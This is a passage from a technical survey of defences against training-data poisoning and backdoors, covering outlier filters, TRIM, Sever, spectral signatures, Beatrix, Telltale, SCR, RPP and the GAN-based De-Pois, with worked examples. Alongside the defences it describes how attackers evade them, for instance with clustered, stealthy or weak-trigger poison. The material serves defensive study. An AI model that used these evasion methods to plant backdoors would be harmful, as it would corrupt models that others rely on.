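Steinhardt and colleagues turned this kind of reasoning into an approximate upper limit on the harm from any attack that a given filter lets through. Let $D_c$ be the $n$ clean training points, $L$ the total loss on them, $\epsilon$ the number of poisoned points divided by $n$, and $F$ the set of points that the filter would keep. The worst average loss on test data is then at most about

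$$\min_\theta \left[ \frac{1}{n} L(\theta; D_c) + \epsilon \max_{(x,y) \in F} \ell(\theta; x, y) \right].$$

The second term puts all the poison at the most harmful point the filter allows. Training adjusts the parameters $\theta$ to reduce the total loss. Because losses are never negative, the loss on the clean points cannot exceed that total. If the total is small even with the worst poison the filter allows, the model must still fit the clean data well.

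The bound depends on three assumptions. Loss on the clean training data must be close to loss on test data, which requires enough examples and a model that does not overfit. The filter must not remove clean points that matter to the model. The loss must also be convex in the parameters, so that training cannot get stuck in a false minimum, and ordinary neural networks do not meet this condition. Computing the bound also requires the clean data, so it can help a defender choose a filter on a known dataset but cannot certify a model trained on suspect data.

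Steinhardt and colleagues first ran the filters with the true centroids, which no real defender would know, and the results varied greatly between datasets. On handwritten 1s and 7s, and on pictures of dogs and fish, none of the attacks they tried raised the error above 4%, even with 30 poisoned points for every 100 clean ones. The certified limits were 7% and 10%. On IMDB, a set of reviews to be classified as positive or negative, 3 poisoned points per 100 clean ones raised the error from 12% to 23%. The IMDB data include counts of almost 90,000 different words, most of them irrelevant, which gives an attacker many ways to make poisoned points that pass the filters.

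In practice, defenders often have to compute the centroids from suspect data, so the poison can move the filter. In the worked example, four poisoned points at (3.5,2) would shift the centroid of the 1s to 2.75 and the slab's limit from 4 to about 5. The attacker could then place the next points at the new limit. When the centroids were computed from poisoned data, again with 30 poisoned points per 100 clean ones, the error on the digits reached 40%. With 5 or fewer per 100, the digits were still safe. Defenders using these filters should therefore compute the centroids from a trusted set.

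### TRIM: fitting the points with the smallest errors

Other filters measure how well a model fits each point. In *Manipulating Machine Learning*, Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018) designed one such filter, TRIM, for linear regression, which predicts a number instead of a class. In one of their examples, the model predicted doses of warfarin, a blood thinner, and their strongest attack changed the doses of 75% of patients by an average of 93%.

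TRIM needs to know how many points are poisoned. If $n$ of the $N$ points are clean, it proceeds as follows:

1. Choose $n$ points at random and fit a model to them.
2. Use this model to predict all $N$ points, and keep the $n$ with the smallest errors.
3. Fit a new model to those points. Repeat from step 2 until the loss stops changing.

In a small example, four clean points lie at (1,1), (2,2), (4,4) and (5,5), and a poisoned one lies at (3,9). If the first random choice leaves out (5,5), the best-fitting line for the other four points is $y = 1.6x$. Its errors are 0.6, 1.2, 2.4 and 3.0 on the clean points and 4.2 on the poisoned one. TRIM then drops the poisoned point, fits $y = x$ and stops.

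TRIM can also get stuck. Let the clean points be (1,1), (2,2), (3,3) and (4,4), with poison at (5,0), and suppose TRIM first leaves out (1,1). The line that best fits the other four points is $y = 4 - 0.5x$. The clean point (1,1) has the largest error, 2.5, while the poisoned point has an error of only 1.5, so TRIM leaves out (1,1) again and stops with the poison still in the data. Running TRIM from several random starting subsets and keeping the result with the lowest loss reduces this risk.

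Jagielski and colleagues proved a guarantee for the best possible choice of points, which TRIM does not always find. Let $\alpha$ be the number of poisoned points divided by the number of clean ones. On at least a fraction $1-\alpha$ of the clean points, the average squared error is at most

$$1 + \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

times the loss of a model trained on clean data alone. With one poisoned point for every five clean ones, this factor is 1.25. In most of their experiments on warfarin doses, loans and house prices, TRIM's error was within 1% of the clean model's.

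### Sever: scoring points by their gradients

Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2018), in *Sever*, scored points by how they pull on the model. A point's gradient $g_i$ gives the direction and strength of that pull on the parameters. For a few poisoned points to change the model much, their gradients have to be large and point roughly the same way. Sever repeats four steps:

1. Train a model in the usual way on the remaining points.
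2. Compute every point's gradient and subtract the average gradient $\bar{g}$.
3. Find the direction $v$ in which these differences are largest overall (the top singular vector of the matrix that contains them).
4. Give each point the score $\tau_i = ((g_i - \bar{g}) \cdot v)^2$ and remove those with the highest scores.

For example, fitting a line through the origin, $y = wx$, to all five points in the first set of the TRIM example gives a best slope of about 1.33. The clean points have gradients of 0.3, 1.3, 5.2 and 8.2, and the poisoned one has −15.1. The gradients average zero, and a one-parameter model has only one direction, so each score is the gradient squared. The clean points score 0.1, 1.7, 27 and 67, and the poisoned one scores 227.

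In models with many parameters, the choice of direction distinguishes Sever from a filter that just removes large gradients. Diakonikolas and colleagues proved that the error caused by the poisoned data does not grow with the number of parameters, provided that the clean gradients do not vary too much in any direction. Unlike the 2017 bound, this result also covers non-convex losses, but for those it guarantees only a point where training would nearly stop, which may not be a good model.

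### Coordinated poison

Most of these filters score each point separately, but an attacker can plan all the poisoned points together. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) presents attacks designed to pass five filters: the sphere, the slab, distance to the fifth-nearest neighbour, training loss, and one that flags points outside the main directions of variation in the data.

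Koh and colleagues put the poisoned points in a few tight groups, so each point has close neighbours that are all poisoned. The model is also more likely to fit a group than an isolated point, so the group's training loss can be low. A small group hardly moves the class centroids that the sphere and slab filters rely on, so for these filters they searched for the most harmful positions within the permitted region.

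The attacks added 3 poisoned points per 100 clean ones, and each filter removed the 5% of each class that looked most suspicious. The error still rose from 3% to 24% on the Enron collection of spam and ordinary emails, and from 12% to 29% on IMDB. The filters removed more points than the attacks had added, but many of those points were clean. Older attacks that ignored the filters did little damage in the same tests.

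The attacker had considerable advantages, including knowledge of the clean training data, the test data and the training method. When Koh and colleagues changed the defender's loss function or training algorithm without adapting the attack, the loss filter prevented much of the damage. The models were linear, and a person might have noticed the poisoned text because it did not have to form real sentences. Still, the experiments show that it is unsafe to assume data are clean just because they have passed an outlier filter.

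Sever did better against attacks generated by the same method. With 1 poisoned email per 100 clean ones, its worst error on Enron was 7.3%, while the worst errors of the simpler filters ranged from 13.4% to 20.5%. At 3 per 100, Sever's worst error was 13.5%. Some of the poisoned emails had a gradient of zero because the model already classified them as the attacker wanted, and Sever could detect them only after it had removed others. A third round of removal reduced the error in these cases to 7.4% or less. Diakonikolas and colleagues reported the attack settings that hurt Sever most, but they did not design a new attack around its gradient scores, and an attacker who did so might do more harm.

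### How the filters perform now

Filters based on distance and labels are still in use. The Alan Turing Institute's guide *Data Poisoning Detection* lists statistical outlier analysis as one method, but warns about false positives and poison that imitates clean data. These filters also serve as baselines for newer detectors, such as De-Pois (see the section on GANs).

Screening can work very well when the defender knows what the poison looks like. Gulciftci and Gursoy (2025), in *Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models*, studied an attack whose poisoned points cluster near the centre of the wrong class. Their filter flagged points that were unusually close to their neighbours, whereas an ordinary outlier filter flags points that are unusually far away. It found every poisoned point on MNIST and CIFAR-10 without flagging a clean one. But they built it for this one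 attack, and an attacker could avoid it by spreading the points out.

A well-hidden backdoor can evade outlier detection even in tables with few columns. *CatBack* (2025) describes an attack on tabular data and tests it against two common outlier detectors, Isolation Forest and DBSCAN. In a table of about 26,000 rows, 520 of them poisoned, Isolation Forest flagged 520 rows, all of them clean. DBSCAN flagged 94 of the poisoned rows (18%) and 14,204 of the clean ones (56%), which is worse than picking rows at random.

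Regression has a similar problem. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, designed an attack in which each poisoned point does less damage but is less likely to be detected, and the attacker adds more points to compensate. An attacker could plausibly do this where the data come from many identical sensors with the same security flaw. The attack got past existing defences, including TRIM, although the attacker did not know which one the defender was using. Some defences left the model worse off than having no defence.

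Carnerero-Cano and colleagues also point out that most of these methods need the share of poisoned points in advance, and that a wrong guess can harm a model even when its training data is clean. Their alternative, BayesClean, does not need that figure because it rejects points based on the model's uncertainty about each prediction. It improved on earlier defences when the attack was stealthy and used many poisoned points.

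These filters are still a sensible first step for finding wrong labels, data-entry errors and crude poison, especially in small tables with well-separated classes. They run quickly, and a person can check why a filter flagged a point. Because filtering can also make a model worse, a defender should train one model with the filter and one without, and compare their accuracy on trusted examples. The comparison will show whether the filter has removed useful data, but not whether a backdoor has survived.

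## Screening data with the features of a trained model

A trigger may change only a few pixels, so distances between raw images rarely reveal a backdoor. The features of a network that has learned the backdoor can reveal much more, because the trigger alone is enough to predict the attacker's label and training therefore tends to strengthen the network's response to it. Most detectors of backdoor data rely on this. The defender trains a temporary model on the suspect data, looks for poisoned points in its features or in the record of its training, and removes them before training the real model.

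### Activation clustering

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, proposed an early detector of this kind that needs no trusted set. Suppose an attacker stamps some 6s and labels them 7. The network learns to output 7 both for these and for real 7s, but for different reasons. It responds to the shape of a 6 plus the trigger in one case, and to the shape of a 7 in the other. The difference shows up in the last hidden layer, whose features feed directly into the output. The algorithm has five steps:

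1. Train a network on the suspect data.
2. Run every training point through it and record the features in the last hidden layer.
3. Sort the points by class, and compress each point's features to about ten numbers.
4. Split each class into two clusters with k-means, which places two centres and assigns each point to the nearer one.
5. Decide whether either cluster is poisoned.

The last step is necessary because k-means returns two clusters even when a class is clean. Chen and colleagues tried three ways of deciding whether a class was poisoned. The quickest is to compare the sizes of the clusters. In their tests, clean classes split no more unevenly than 70 to 30, while poison usually formed a much smaller cluster. Another is the silhouette score, which measures how well two clusters fit the data. Clean classes scored at most 0.11 and poisoned ones between 0.09 and 0.33, so the ranges overlapped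 slightly.

The most reliable way to check whether a suspect cluster was poisoned was to train a new model without it and use that model to classify the points left out. Let $l$ be the number of these points that the new model assigns to their given label, and $p$ the number it assigns to the most common other class. If $l/p$ is below 1, the cluster is probably poisoned. In the tests, this ratio was at most 0.13 for poisoned clusters and at least 3.5 for clean ones.

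On MNIST, with 10% of each class poisoned, clustering the trained model's features separated poisoned from clean digits with 99.97% accuracy, compared with 58.6% for clustering the raw pixels. The method also worked when Chen and colleagues merged the 7s, 8s and 9s into one class, which might have split by digit instead. They explain that a network has to learn the difference between the attacker's source class and the target class, but does not need to separate digits that share a label.

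These attacks poisoned at least a tenth of the target class, and most used an obvious trigger. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes that a subtler trigger, such as a single pixel on CIFAR-10, can leave the two groups poorly separated.

### Spectral signatures

Two groups that overlap too much for clustering may still differ in their averages. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, used this difference to score each point. Their score has the same form as Sever's, but with features in place of gradients. After training a network on the suspect data, the defender repeats these steps for each class:

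1. Take the feature vector $R(x_i)$ of every point in the class and compute their average, $\hat{R}$.
2. Subtract the average from every vector, and put the results in the rows of a matrix $M$.
3. As in Sever, find the direction $v$ of greatest spread (the top right singular vector of $M$, which has length 1).
4. Give each point the score $\tau_i = \big((R(x_i) - \hat{R}) \cdot v\big)^2$.
5. Remove the $1.5\epsilon$ points with the highest scores, where $\epsilon$ is an upper limit on the number of poisoned points in the class.

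The defender then trains a new network from scratch on the remaining data.

Suppose a class has eight points with two features each, and the last two points are poisoned. The average is (5,5).

| Point | Centred | Distance from average | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3,3) | (−2,−2) | 2.83 | 8 | Removed |
| (5,5) | (0,0) | 0 | 0 | Kept |
| (7,1) | (2,−4) | 4.47 | 2 | Kept |
| (1,7) | (−4,2) | 4.47 | 2 | Kept |
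| (5,3) | (0,−2) | 2.00 | 2 | Kept |
| (3,5) | (−2,0) | 2.00 | 2 | Kept |
| (9,7), poisoned | (4,2) | 4.47 | 18 | Removed |
| (7,9), poisoned | (2,4) | 4.47 | 18 | Removed |

The centred points are most spread out along the diagonal, so $v = (1,1)/\sqrt{2}$. Their squared projections sum to 52 along $v$ and 44 at right angles to it. The point (9,7) has projection $(4+2)/\sqrt{2} = 4.24$, whose square is 18. Distance from the average would not have identified the poisoned points, because two clean points are as far away as they are. Those two clean points lie on opposite sides of the average, while the poisoned points lie on the same side and shift $v$ towards their direction.

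With $\epsilon = 2$, the rule removes three points, one of them clean. It also removes points from classes that contain no poison. A defender who allows for 500 poisoned images in each CIFAR-10 class would discard 750 from every class, or about 15% of the data.

Tran and colleagues also proved when the score must work. Let $q$ be the poisoned share of the class, $\mu_c$ and $\mu_p$ the average features of its clean and poisoned points, and $\sigma^2$ a limit on the variance of either group in any direction. Removing the highest scores then separates the groups almost completely if

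$$\lVert \mu_c - \mu_p \rVert_2^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{q}.$$

The gap between the averages adds variance in its own direction. If it adds enough, the top singular vector points roughly from one group to the other. When $q$ is 5%, the averages must be about $11\sigma$ apart, and when $q$ is 1%, about $24\sigma$. The formula's constants are somewhat arbitrary, but a small attack is harder to find because a smaller $q$ requires a larger gap.

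In the main experiments on CIFAR-10, Tran and colleagues added 250 or 500 poisoned images to a class with 5,000 clean ones. The triggers were single pixels or small shapes. One round of removal eliminated all the poisoned images in 9 of 16 runs and left 57 of 250 in the worst run. After retraining, the attack success rate was within 1 percentage point of a clean network's in every run. The same calculation on raw pixels did not work, and neither did methods like Sever, which look for points that reduce overall accuracy.

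The spectral signatures method works only if the poison shifts the average features, and some attacks avoid this. Against the attack in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019), it found no poisoned images for most of the class pairs tested. Researchers still use and adjust the method. For example, *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies it to models of computer code.

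### Beatrix: correlations between features

Many early attacks used the same trigger on every image, which helps give the poisoned points a common shift. In a dynamic backdoor, each image has its own trigger, and a trigger made for one image does not work on another. *The "Beatrix" Resurrections* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2022) presents Beatrix, a detector designed for this case. Beatrix does not require poisoned and clean points to have different average features. Unlike some other detectors, it also does not require features to follow a normal distribution, and about 60% of the features that Ma, Wang and colleagues tested did not follow one.

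Beatrix measures which features occur together. A layer of an image network contains many channels, each of which responds to some pattern at every position in the image. If $v$ is the table of responses, with one row per channel and one column per position, the Gram matrix is

$$G = vv^{\top}.$$

Each entry of $G$ is the sum, over all positions, of the product of two channels' responses. Suppose each of two channels has a response of 2 at one position and 0 at another. Their entry is $2 \times 2 + 0 \times 0 = 4$ if they respond at the same position, and $2 \times 0 + 0 \times 2 = 0$ if they respond at different positions. Each channel's average response is 1 in both cases, so a method that used only averages would miss the difference. Beatrix also computes versions of $G$ from higher powers of the responses, which give more weight to strong responses.

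For each class, the defender uses a few clean images to compute the median of every entry and the typical distance from that median. An entry in a suspect image counts as abnormal if it lies more than ten of these distances from the median. The image's score is the excess beyond this limit, averaged over all entries, and the defender sets the cut-off from the scores of clean images.

Beatrix had an F1 score of 91.1% against dynamic backdoors, compared with 36.9% for the best existing method. F1 falls with both missed poison and false alarms. Beatrix makes weaker assumptions about the poison, but it needs a trusted set. Ma and colleagues used 30 images per class and could still identify the attacked class when up to 5 of the 30 were poisoned. They built Beatrix to inspect inputs to a finished model, but later researchers have also used it to screen training data.

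### Telltale: the record of training

All of these methods examine a network after training has ended. *Try to Poison My Deep Learning Data?* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, NDSS security conference, 2025) presents Telltale, which examines how the loss on each training point changes from one pass through the data to the next. Unlike them, Telltale does not assume that poisoned points look different in the finished network's features. It also needs no trusted set, estimate of the poisoning rate or class labels.

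A simple rule about the loss would not work. Poisoned points had a lower loss than clean ones under an ordinary backdoor, but a higher loss under Narcissus, a clean-label attack. In a partial backdoor, where the trigger works only on images from one class, the two groups overlapped. Telltale therefore compares the shapes of the loss curves:

1. Train a model on the suspect data and record the loss on every point after each pass.
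2. Discard the early part of each record, before the loss on separate validation data has levelled off. The later part separates poisoned from clean points better.
3. Compress each remaining curve to a short list of numbers with a small neural network.
4. Apply a Fourier transform, which describes a curve as a sum of waves of different frequencies.
5. Group the results with DBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense clusters and treats isolated points as outliers. It does not need to know the number of clusters, so a clean dataset can remain in one piece.

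Without the Fourier transform, Telltale's false positive rate on CIFAR-10 rose to about 40%. With it, Telltale found between 97.2% and 99.9% of the poisoned images from four dirty-label attacks and flagged at most 0.23% of clean images. Against Narcissus, which needed only 25 poisoned images, Telltale found about 24 of them but also flagged around 300 clean images.

Telltale also worked on text, sound and a model that estimates people's ages. Its lowest detection rate was 94.65%, on spoken digits. On a CIFAR-10 training set with no poison, it flagged 1.24% of images, compared with 37% for ASSET, a detector that uses a trusted set. Telltale relies on the assumption that the losses of poisoned and clean points vary differently late in training, and an attacker might find a way to make those losses vary more alike.

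### SCR: comparing each point with its own clean version

Two clean images in the same class, such as a white cat on a sofa and a black cat in grass, may differ more in their features than a clean cat and a poisoned one. Beatrix compares every image in a class with the same medians, so it can confuse ordinary variation with poison. In November 2026, Yang, Huang and colleagues proposed Semantic Counterfactual Residualization (*SCR*), which makes a separate comparison for each data point.

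The defender trains a network on the suspect data and computes the features $h_i$ of each suspect point and $h_j^r$ of each trusted example. SCR then rebuilds $h_i$ as closely as it can from trusted examples with the same label, by finding the weights that solve

$$\min_{\alpha}\; \Big\lVert h_i - \sum_j \alpha_{ij} h_j^r \Big\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert \alpha \rVert_2^2, \qquad \alpha_{ij} \ge 0, \quad \sum_j \alpha_{ij} = 1.$$

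The weights form a mixture, and the term with $\lambda$ discourages SCR from relying on a single example. What the mixture cannot reproduce is the residual,

$$r_i = h_i - \sum_j \alpha_{ij} h_j^r.$$

Suppose two trusted examples have features (0,0) and (4,0), and $\lambda$ is zero for simplicity. SCR can rebuild a clean point at (1,0) exactly as a mixture of the two, so its residual is zero. The nearest mixture to a poisoned point at (3,2) is (3,0), which leaves a residual of (0,2). This removes the horizontal variation, which the trusted examples also show. Subtracting the average of the trusted examples would have left (−1,0) for the clean point and (1,2) for the poisoned one.

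A large residual does not prove that a point is poisoned, because the trusted examples may not cover every kind of clean image. SCR therefore looks for a shift that many points share:

1. In each class, model the residuals as a mixture of two groups, one centred on zero and one centred on an unknown shift $u_c$. Estimate the shift and the size of each group.
2. Measure the length of the shift, adjusted for the number of features. Treat a class as suspicious only if its shift is far larger than is typical across all classes.
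3. In a suspicious class, score each point by how far its residual extends in the direction of the shift, $s_i = r_i \cdot u_c / \lVert u_c \rVert_2$.
4. Compute the same score for the trusted examples, rebuilding each one from the others. Use these scores to set a cut-off that about 1% of clean points should exceed, and flag suspect points above it.

Yang and colleagues tested SCR with 30 trusted examples per class. They used eight dirty-label and four clean-label attacks on CIFAR-10, with poisoning rates from 1% to 5%. They left out three of the clean-label attacks on CIFAR-100 (100 classes) and Tiny ImageNet (200 classes) because those attacks did not work well enough. The table gives averages over the attacks on each dataset, with the best of eight other detectors for comparison.

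| Dataset | Attacks | SCR detection rate | SCR false positive rate | Best other detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 12 | 99.71% | 1.96% | 85.95% |
| CIFAR-100 | 9 | 99.87% | 0.43% | 68.82% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 9 | 99.81% | 0.23% | 87.00% |

SCR's lowest detection rate in any test was 98.2%. On every dataset, each of the other detectors missed more than a fifth of the poison from at least one attack. Beatrix averaged 81% on CIFAR-10 but 37% on CIFAR-100. The comparison did not include Telltale.

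After removing the flagged images and retraining, Yang and colleagues measured an average attack success rate below 1% on all three datasets. Removing the same number of images at random from each class left the rate at about 60% or more. On the original, unpoisoned datasets, SCR found no suspicious classes and removed nothing.

SCR's false positive rates are low partly because it removes nothing from most classes. For a simple patch trigger on CIFAR-10, the rate was 1.02%, which means SCR discarded about 505 clean images, slightly more than the 491 poisoned images it found. If all the discarded clean images were in the attacked class, they made up about a tenth of that class's clean images. When Yang and colleagues omitted the test for suspicious classes, the average false positive rate rose to between 47% and 63%.

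That test also relies on one class standing out from the others. An attacker who plants backdoors for many classes could raise the typical shift and hide all of them, and Yang and colleagues leave such attacks to future work. The trusted set can also be large, since 30 examples per class means 6,000 for Tiny ImageNet. SCR became less accurate with far fewer examples.

### RPP: certified detection on imbalanced data

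Many real datasets have a few large classes and many small ones. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *RPP*, found that this imbalance makes backdoors easier to plant and harder to detect. The attacker relabels images from small classes as the largest class, which the model already tends to favour. Activation clustering found 61.8% of the poisoned images in a version of MNIST whose largest class was twice the size of the others, but 0.1% when the largest class was 200 times their size.

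RPP, published in February 2026, avoids statistics about whole classes. It tests each image separately, using only the model's output probabilities. RPP stands for Randomized Probability Perturbation, and its score is

$$\Delta P(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\eta}\,\lVert p(x) - p(x + \eta) \rVert_\infty,$$

where $p(x)$ is the list of class probabilities for image $x$, and $\eta$ is random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. The double bars with the infinity sign mean the largest change in any one probability. If noise lowers the probability of a clean 7 from 0.9 to 0.5, and no other probability changes more, that noisy copy contributes 0.4. A stamped image whose main probability falls only from 0.99 to 0.97 contributes 0.02. Triggers tend to survive noise, so RPP flags images with unusually low scores. Lin and colleagues used three noisy copies per image in most tests.

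"Certified" refers to two separate claims. The first limits false positives. The defender computes the scores of $n$ clean images and sets the cut-off so that about a share $\alpha$ of them fall below it. If the clean images under inspection come from the same distribution, the chance of flagging one is at most

$$\alpha + \frac{1}{n+1}.$$

With $\alpha$ at 5% and 100 clean images, that is about 6%.

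The second claim is that RPP will detect any poisoned image whose trigger $\delta$ is large enough:

$$\lVert \delta \rVert_2 \ge \sigma\left(\Phi^{-1}(p - \zeta) - \Phi^{-1}(\bar{p}_t)\right).$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the model puts the triggered image in the attacker's class, and $\zeta$ is an upper limit on that image's score. $\bar{p}_t$ is an upper limit on the probability that the model puts the untriggered image, with noise added, in the attacker's class. $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function. The claim also assumes that noise always lowers the probability of the attacker's class. With $\sigma = 1$, $p = 0.99$, $\zeta = 0.05$ and $\bar{p}_t = 0.1$, the trigger's length must be at least 2.8. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a white square of 3 by 3 pixels on a black background has a length of 3.

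Neither claim certifies that a particular dataset is clean. The defender does not know the trigger and so cannot check whether it is large enough. The defender also cannot observe $\zeta$, and Lin and colleagues use the detection cut-off in its place. This substitution assumes what the certificate is supposed to prove, because RPP flags any poisoned image whose score is at or below the cut-off, whatever the size of its trigger. The main inequality in the proof is a lower limit on the score, which by itself cannot show that the score is low.

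The limit on false positives did not hold in the experiments. In settings where the false positive rate should have been about 6%, it reached 31.2% on Tiny ImageNet. One possible reason is that the model had trained on the suspect images but not on the clean comparison images, so the two sets of scores were not comparable.

RPP's practical results are more persuasive than its certificates. On a version of CIFAR-10 whose largest class was 100 times the size of the others, RPP found between 52% and 100% of the poison from ten attacks, with false positive rates from 3% to 25%. Activation clustering never found more than 39%. Lin and colleagues also tested an attack that used a weaker trigger on more images. RPP found 99.7% of that poison when the classes were equal in size, but only 46.5% when they were most imbalanced.

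### Whether detection is possible in principle

Every detector described so far assumes that poison differs from clean data in some particular way. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj and colleagues (2023) argue that some such assumption is unavoidable, because without one a backdoor can be indistinguishable from a natural feature.

Suppose 5% of the pictures labelled 0 have a small white square in the corner. An attacker may have added the squares, or one of the scanners that digitised the pictures may have left them. Either cause can produce exactly the same dataset, and a network trained on it will learn the same connection between the square and the label. A detector that has only the dataset must give the same answer in both cases, so it will be wrong in one of them, however much computing power it has.

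Natural features sometimes act like triggers. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) describes patterns that cause backdoor-like errors in models nobody has attacked. Activation clustering could not distinguish sets of clean images from sets that included images with these patterns, and many clean sets looked more suspicious than the sets with the patterns.

To make detection possible, Khaddaj and colleagues assume that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the training data. They can then prove that an algorithm will find it. An attacker may be able to violate the assumption by using a weaker trigger, and a dataset may contain a natural feature that is stronger than the backdoor.

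In *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks*, Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues (2025) seem to reach the opposite conclusion, arguing that effective poisoning always leaves a detectable statistical trace, even if the attacker has unlimited computing power. They do not assume that the backdoor is the strongest feature. Their test's running time grows only polynomially with the size of the dataset. By contrast, they say that exact detection under the strongest-feature assumption requires solving a problem for which no fast general method is known.

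Esfandiari and colleagues instead consider a source of data that was clean at some point and may since have been poisoned. They assume that the attack is effective and that the clean data is exchangeable, meaning that reordering the examples does not change the dataset's probability. They prove that the clean and poisoned datasets then cannot be independent samples from the same distribution, and that a test can detect this.

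In the scanner example, the defender could check whether the 0s in earlier clean data also have white squares. If they do, the squares are natural, and if none do, something has changed. Khaddaj and colleagues' argument applies when the defender has no earlier clean data, so the two results do not contradict each other. The 2025 result does not help the defender if an attacker poisoned the source from the beginning.

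The guarantee is also modest: the test will do better than guessing. In experiments, it performed about as well as the best existing method. On traffic signs it missed slightly more poison but raised slightly fewer false alarms, and on CIFAR-10 it did slightly better on both. Esfandiari and colleagues report that it responded to almost nothing except poison. Even so, a new scanner introduced after the clean data was collected could also change the distribution, and a statistical difference is not enough to determine whether the cause was malicious.

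*Pick your Poison* (2023) reports experiments that tested for backdoors in models trained on different numbers of poisoned images. The more effective a patch attack was, the easier it was to detect. These tests looked for poisoned models rather than individual poisoned points, but they suggest that an attacker can make a backdoor somewhat harder to detect by accepting that it will work less often.

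## Using a GAN to detect poisoned points

A defender with a trusted set can train a GAN on it and use one of the GAN's networks to judge whether a suspect point belongs with the trusted examples, rather than measuring the point's distance from them. The defender does not need to know the attack, and poison in the suspect data cannot influence the detector because the GAN never trains on that data. De-Pois, published in 2021, is the most fully developed method of this kind. Whether such a method works depends on how the discriminator scores poisoned points, which are neither clean nor made by its own generator.

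### Discriminators as anomaly detectors

Researchers had already used GANs to find unusual images. According to *A Survey on GANs for Anomaly Detection* (2019), the first such detector was AnoGAN, in 2017. Its developers trained a GAN on normal images only. To test a new image $x$, AnoGAN searches for the random input $z$ whose generated image $G(z)$ looks most like $x$, and computes

$$A(x) = (1-\lambda)\,\lVert x - G(z) \rVert_1 + \lambda\,\lVert f(x) - f(G(z)) \rVert_1.$$

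Here $f$ gives the features in one layer of the discriminator, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two differences. A normal image should have a close match and a low score. The method is slow because the search has to run again for every image.

The discriminator's output is much quicker to compute, but as explained earlier, it would not distinguish between any points if training reached its ideal end. *Anomaly Detection via Minimum Likelihood Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) describes how detection improves at first and then worsens as training approaches that point. Early in training, the generator's output is close to noise, so the discriminator learns only a loose boundary around the normal data. The boundary tightens as the generator improves, until the discriminator can no longer distinguish generated data from normal data.

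*GAN Ensemble for Anomaly Detection* (2020) argues that, in practice, a GAN learns from a limited number of examples and its generator seldom matches them well. The discriminator therefore continues to give high scores to the training examples and low scores to points far from them. This helps detect crude poison, but an attacker who keeps the poisoned points close to clean ones may still get high scores for them.

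It is also hard to know when to stop training. In *Old is Gold*, Zaheer, Lee and colleagues (2020) found that the accuracy of a detector using both networks could change sharply from one pass through the data to the next. A defender could choose the best pass only by testing the detector on known anomalies. Zaheer and colleagues instead trained the discriminator to tell good reconstructions of an image from bad ones made by an early copy of the generator. On a video benchmark, this raised the AUC by 5.2 percentage points to 98.1% and made the results much steadier.

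Mode collapse, which can make a detector flag legitimate data, may happen quickly. In *Anomaly detection with Wasserstein GAN*, Haloui, Sen Gupta and Feuillard (2018) trained a standard GAN on 100,000 points in seven clusters, and within eight passes the generator was producing points from only one cluster. The risk of mode collapse is one reason to use a Wasserstein GAN, as De-Pois does.

### How De-Pois works

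Anani, Ghanem and Abdel Khaliq (2022), in *Breaking the De-Pois Poisoning Defense*, divide the method into three stages: generating data, building a "mimic model" and recognising poison. In more detail, the defender does the following:

1. Collect a trusted set. The default size is 20% of the training data.
2. Train a conditional GAN on the trusted set, so that it can generate examples for any given label. A third network, the authenticator, supervises this process.
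3. Add the generated examples to the trusted set.
4. Train a conditional Wasserstein GAN, with a gradient penalty, on the enlarged set. Discard its generator and keep its critic as the mimic model.
5. Run the trusted examples through the mimic model and use their scores to set a cut-off.
6. Score each suspect point together with its label, and remove it if the score is below the cut-off.

Step 4 uses the Wasserstein objective and gradient penalty given earlier, with $D(x \mid y)$ in place of $D(x)$. The critic also receives the label $y$, so it can assign a low score to a normal picture of a 7 that is labeled 1. The same design works for regression, where $y$ is a number.

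The "mimic model" is so named because it is meant to imitate a target model trained on clean data. However, the critic only scores how well an input and its label fit the data it learned from, and does not classify inputs.

The generated examples give the second GAN more to train on, but they contain no new information. If every horse in the trusted set is brown, the first generator has no white horses to learn from, and De-Pois may flag white horses as poisoned. The defender has to fill such gaps with real trusted examples.

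### The cut-off on CIFAR-10

De-Pois places the cut-off 1.96 standard deviations below the average trusted score. On CIFAR-10 the average was −0.5726 and the standard deviation was 0.2109, which gives

$$-0.5726 - 1.96 \times 0.2109 \approx -0.986.$$

The published cut-off is −0.9859, so an image with a score of −0.90 would stay in the training set and one with a score of −1.05 would not. The minus signs have no meaning in themselves, because adding the same constant to all of a critic's scores leaves its objective unchanged. Only the position relative to trusted scores matters, so the defender has to recompute the cut-off whenever the critic is retrained.

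The De-Pois paper links this cut-off to a 5% significance level, but the correct figure for a one-sided test is 2.5%. In a normal distribution, 5% of values lie more than 1.96 standard deviations from the average, but half of those are above the average, and De-Pois flags only low scores. A cut-off that flags 5% of clean images would be 1.645 standard deviations below the average, or about −0.92. With 40,000 clean images to screen, a 2.5% rate would produce 1,000 false alarms, compared with 2,000 at 5%. Both figures assume that the scores are normally distributed, which the defender should check.

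The defender should also keep some trusted examples out of the GAN's training and use only those to set the cut-off. Critics tend to score their training examples higher than new clean examples, so a cut-off based on training examples would flag too much clean data.

The gradient penalty limits how much a small alteration can change the critic's score. If the critic were exactly 1-Lipschitz, a CIFAR-10 image with an average score would have to change by at least 0.41, on the scale used for the critic's inputs, to fall below the cut-off. Even a larger alteration may not be enough if the critic is not sensitive to that kind of change.

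### Checking the results

Jian Chen and colleagues tested their defence, De-Pois, against four kinds of attack and compared it with five other defences, including Deep k-NN, TRIM and Sever. The attacks included a clean-label attack, an attack on regression and pGAN, which uses a GAN to generate poisoned data. They reported average accuracy and F1 scores above 0.9 for De-Pois.

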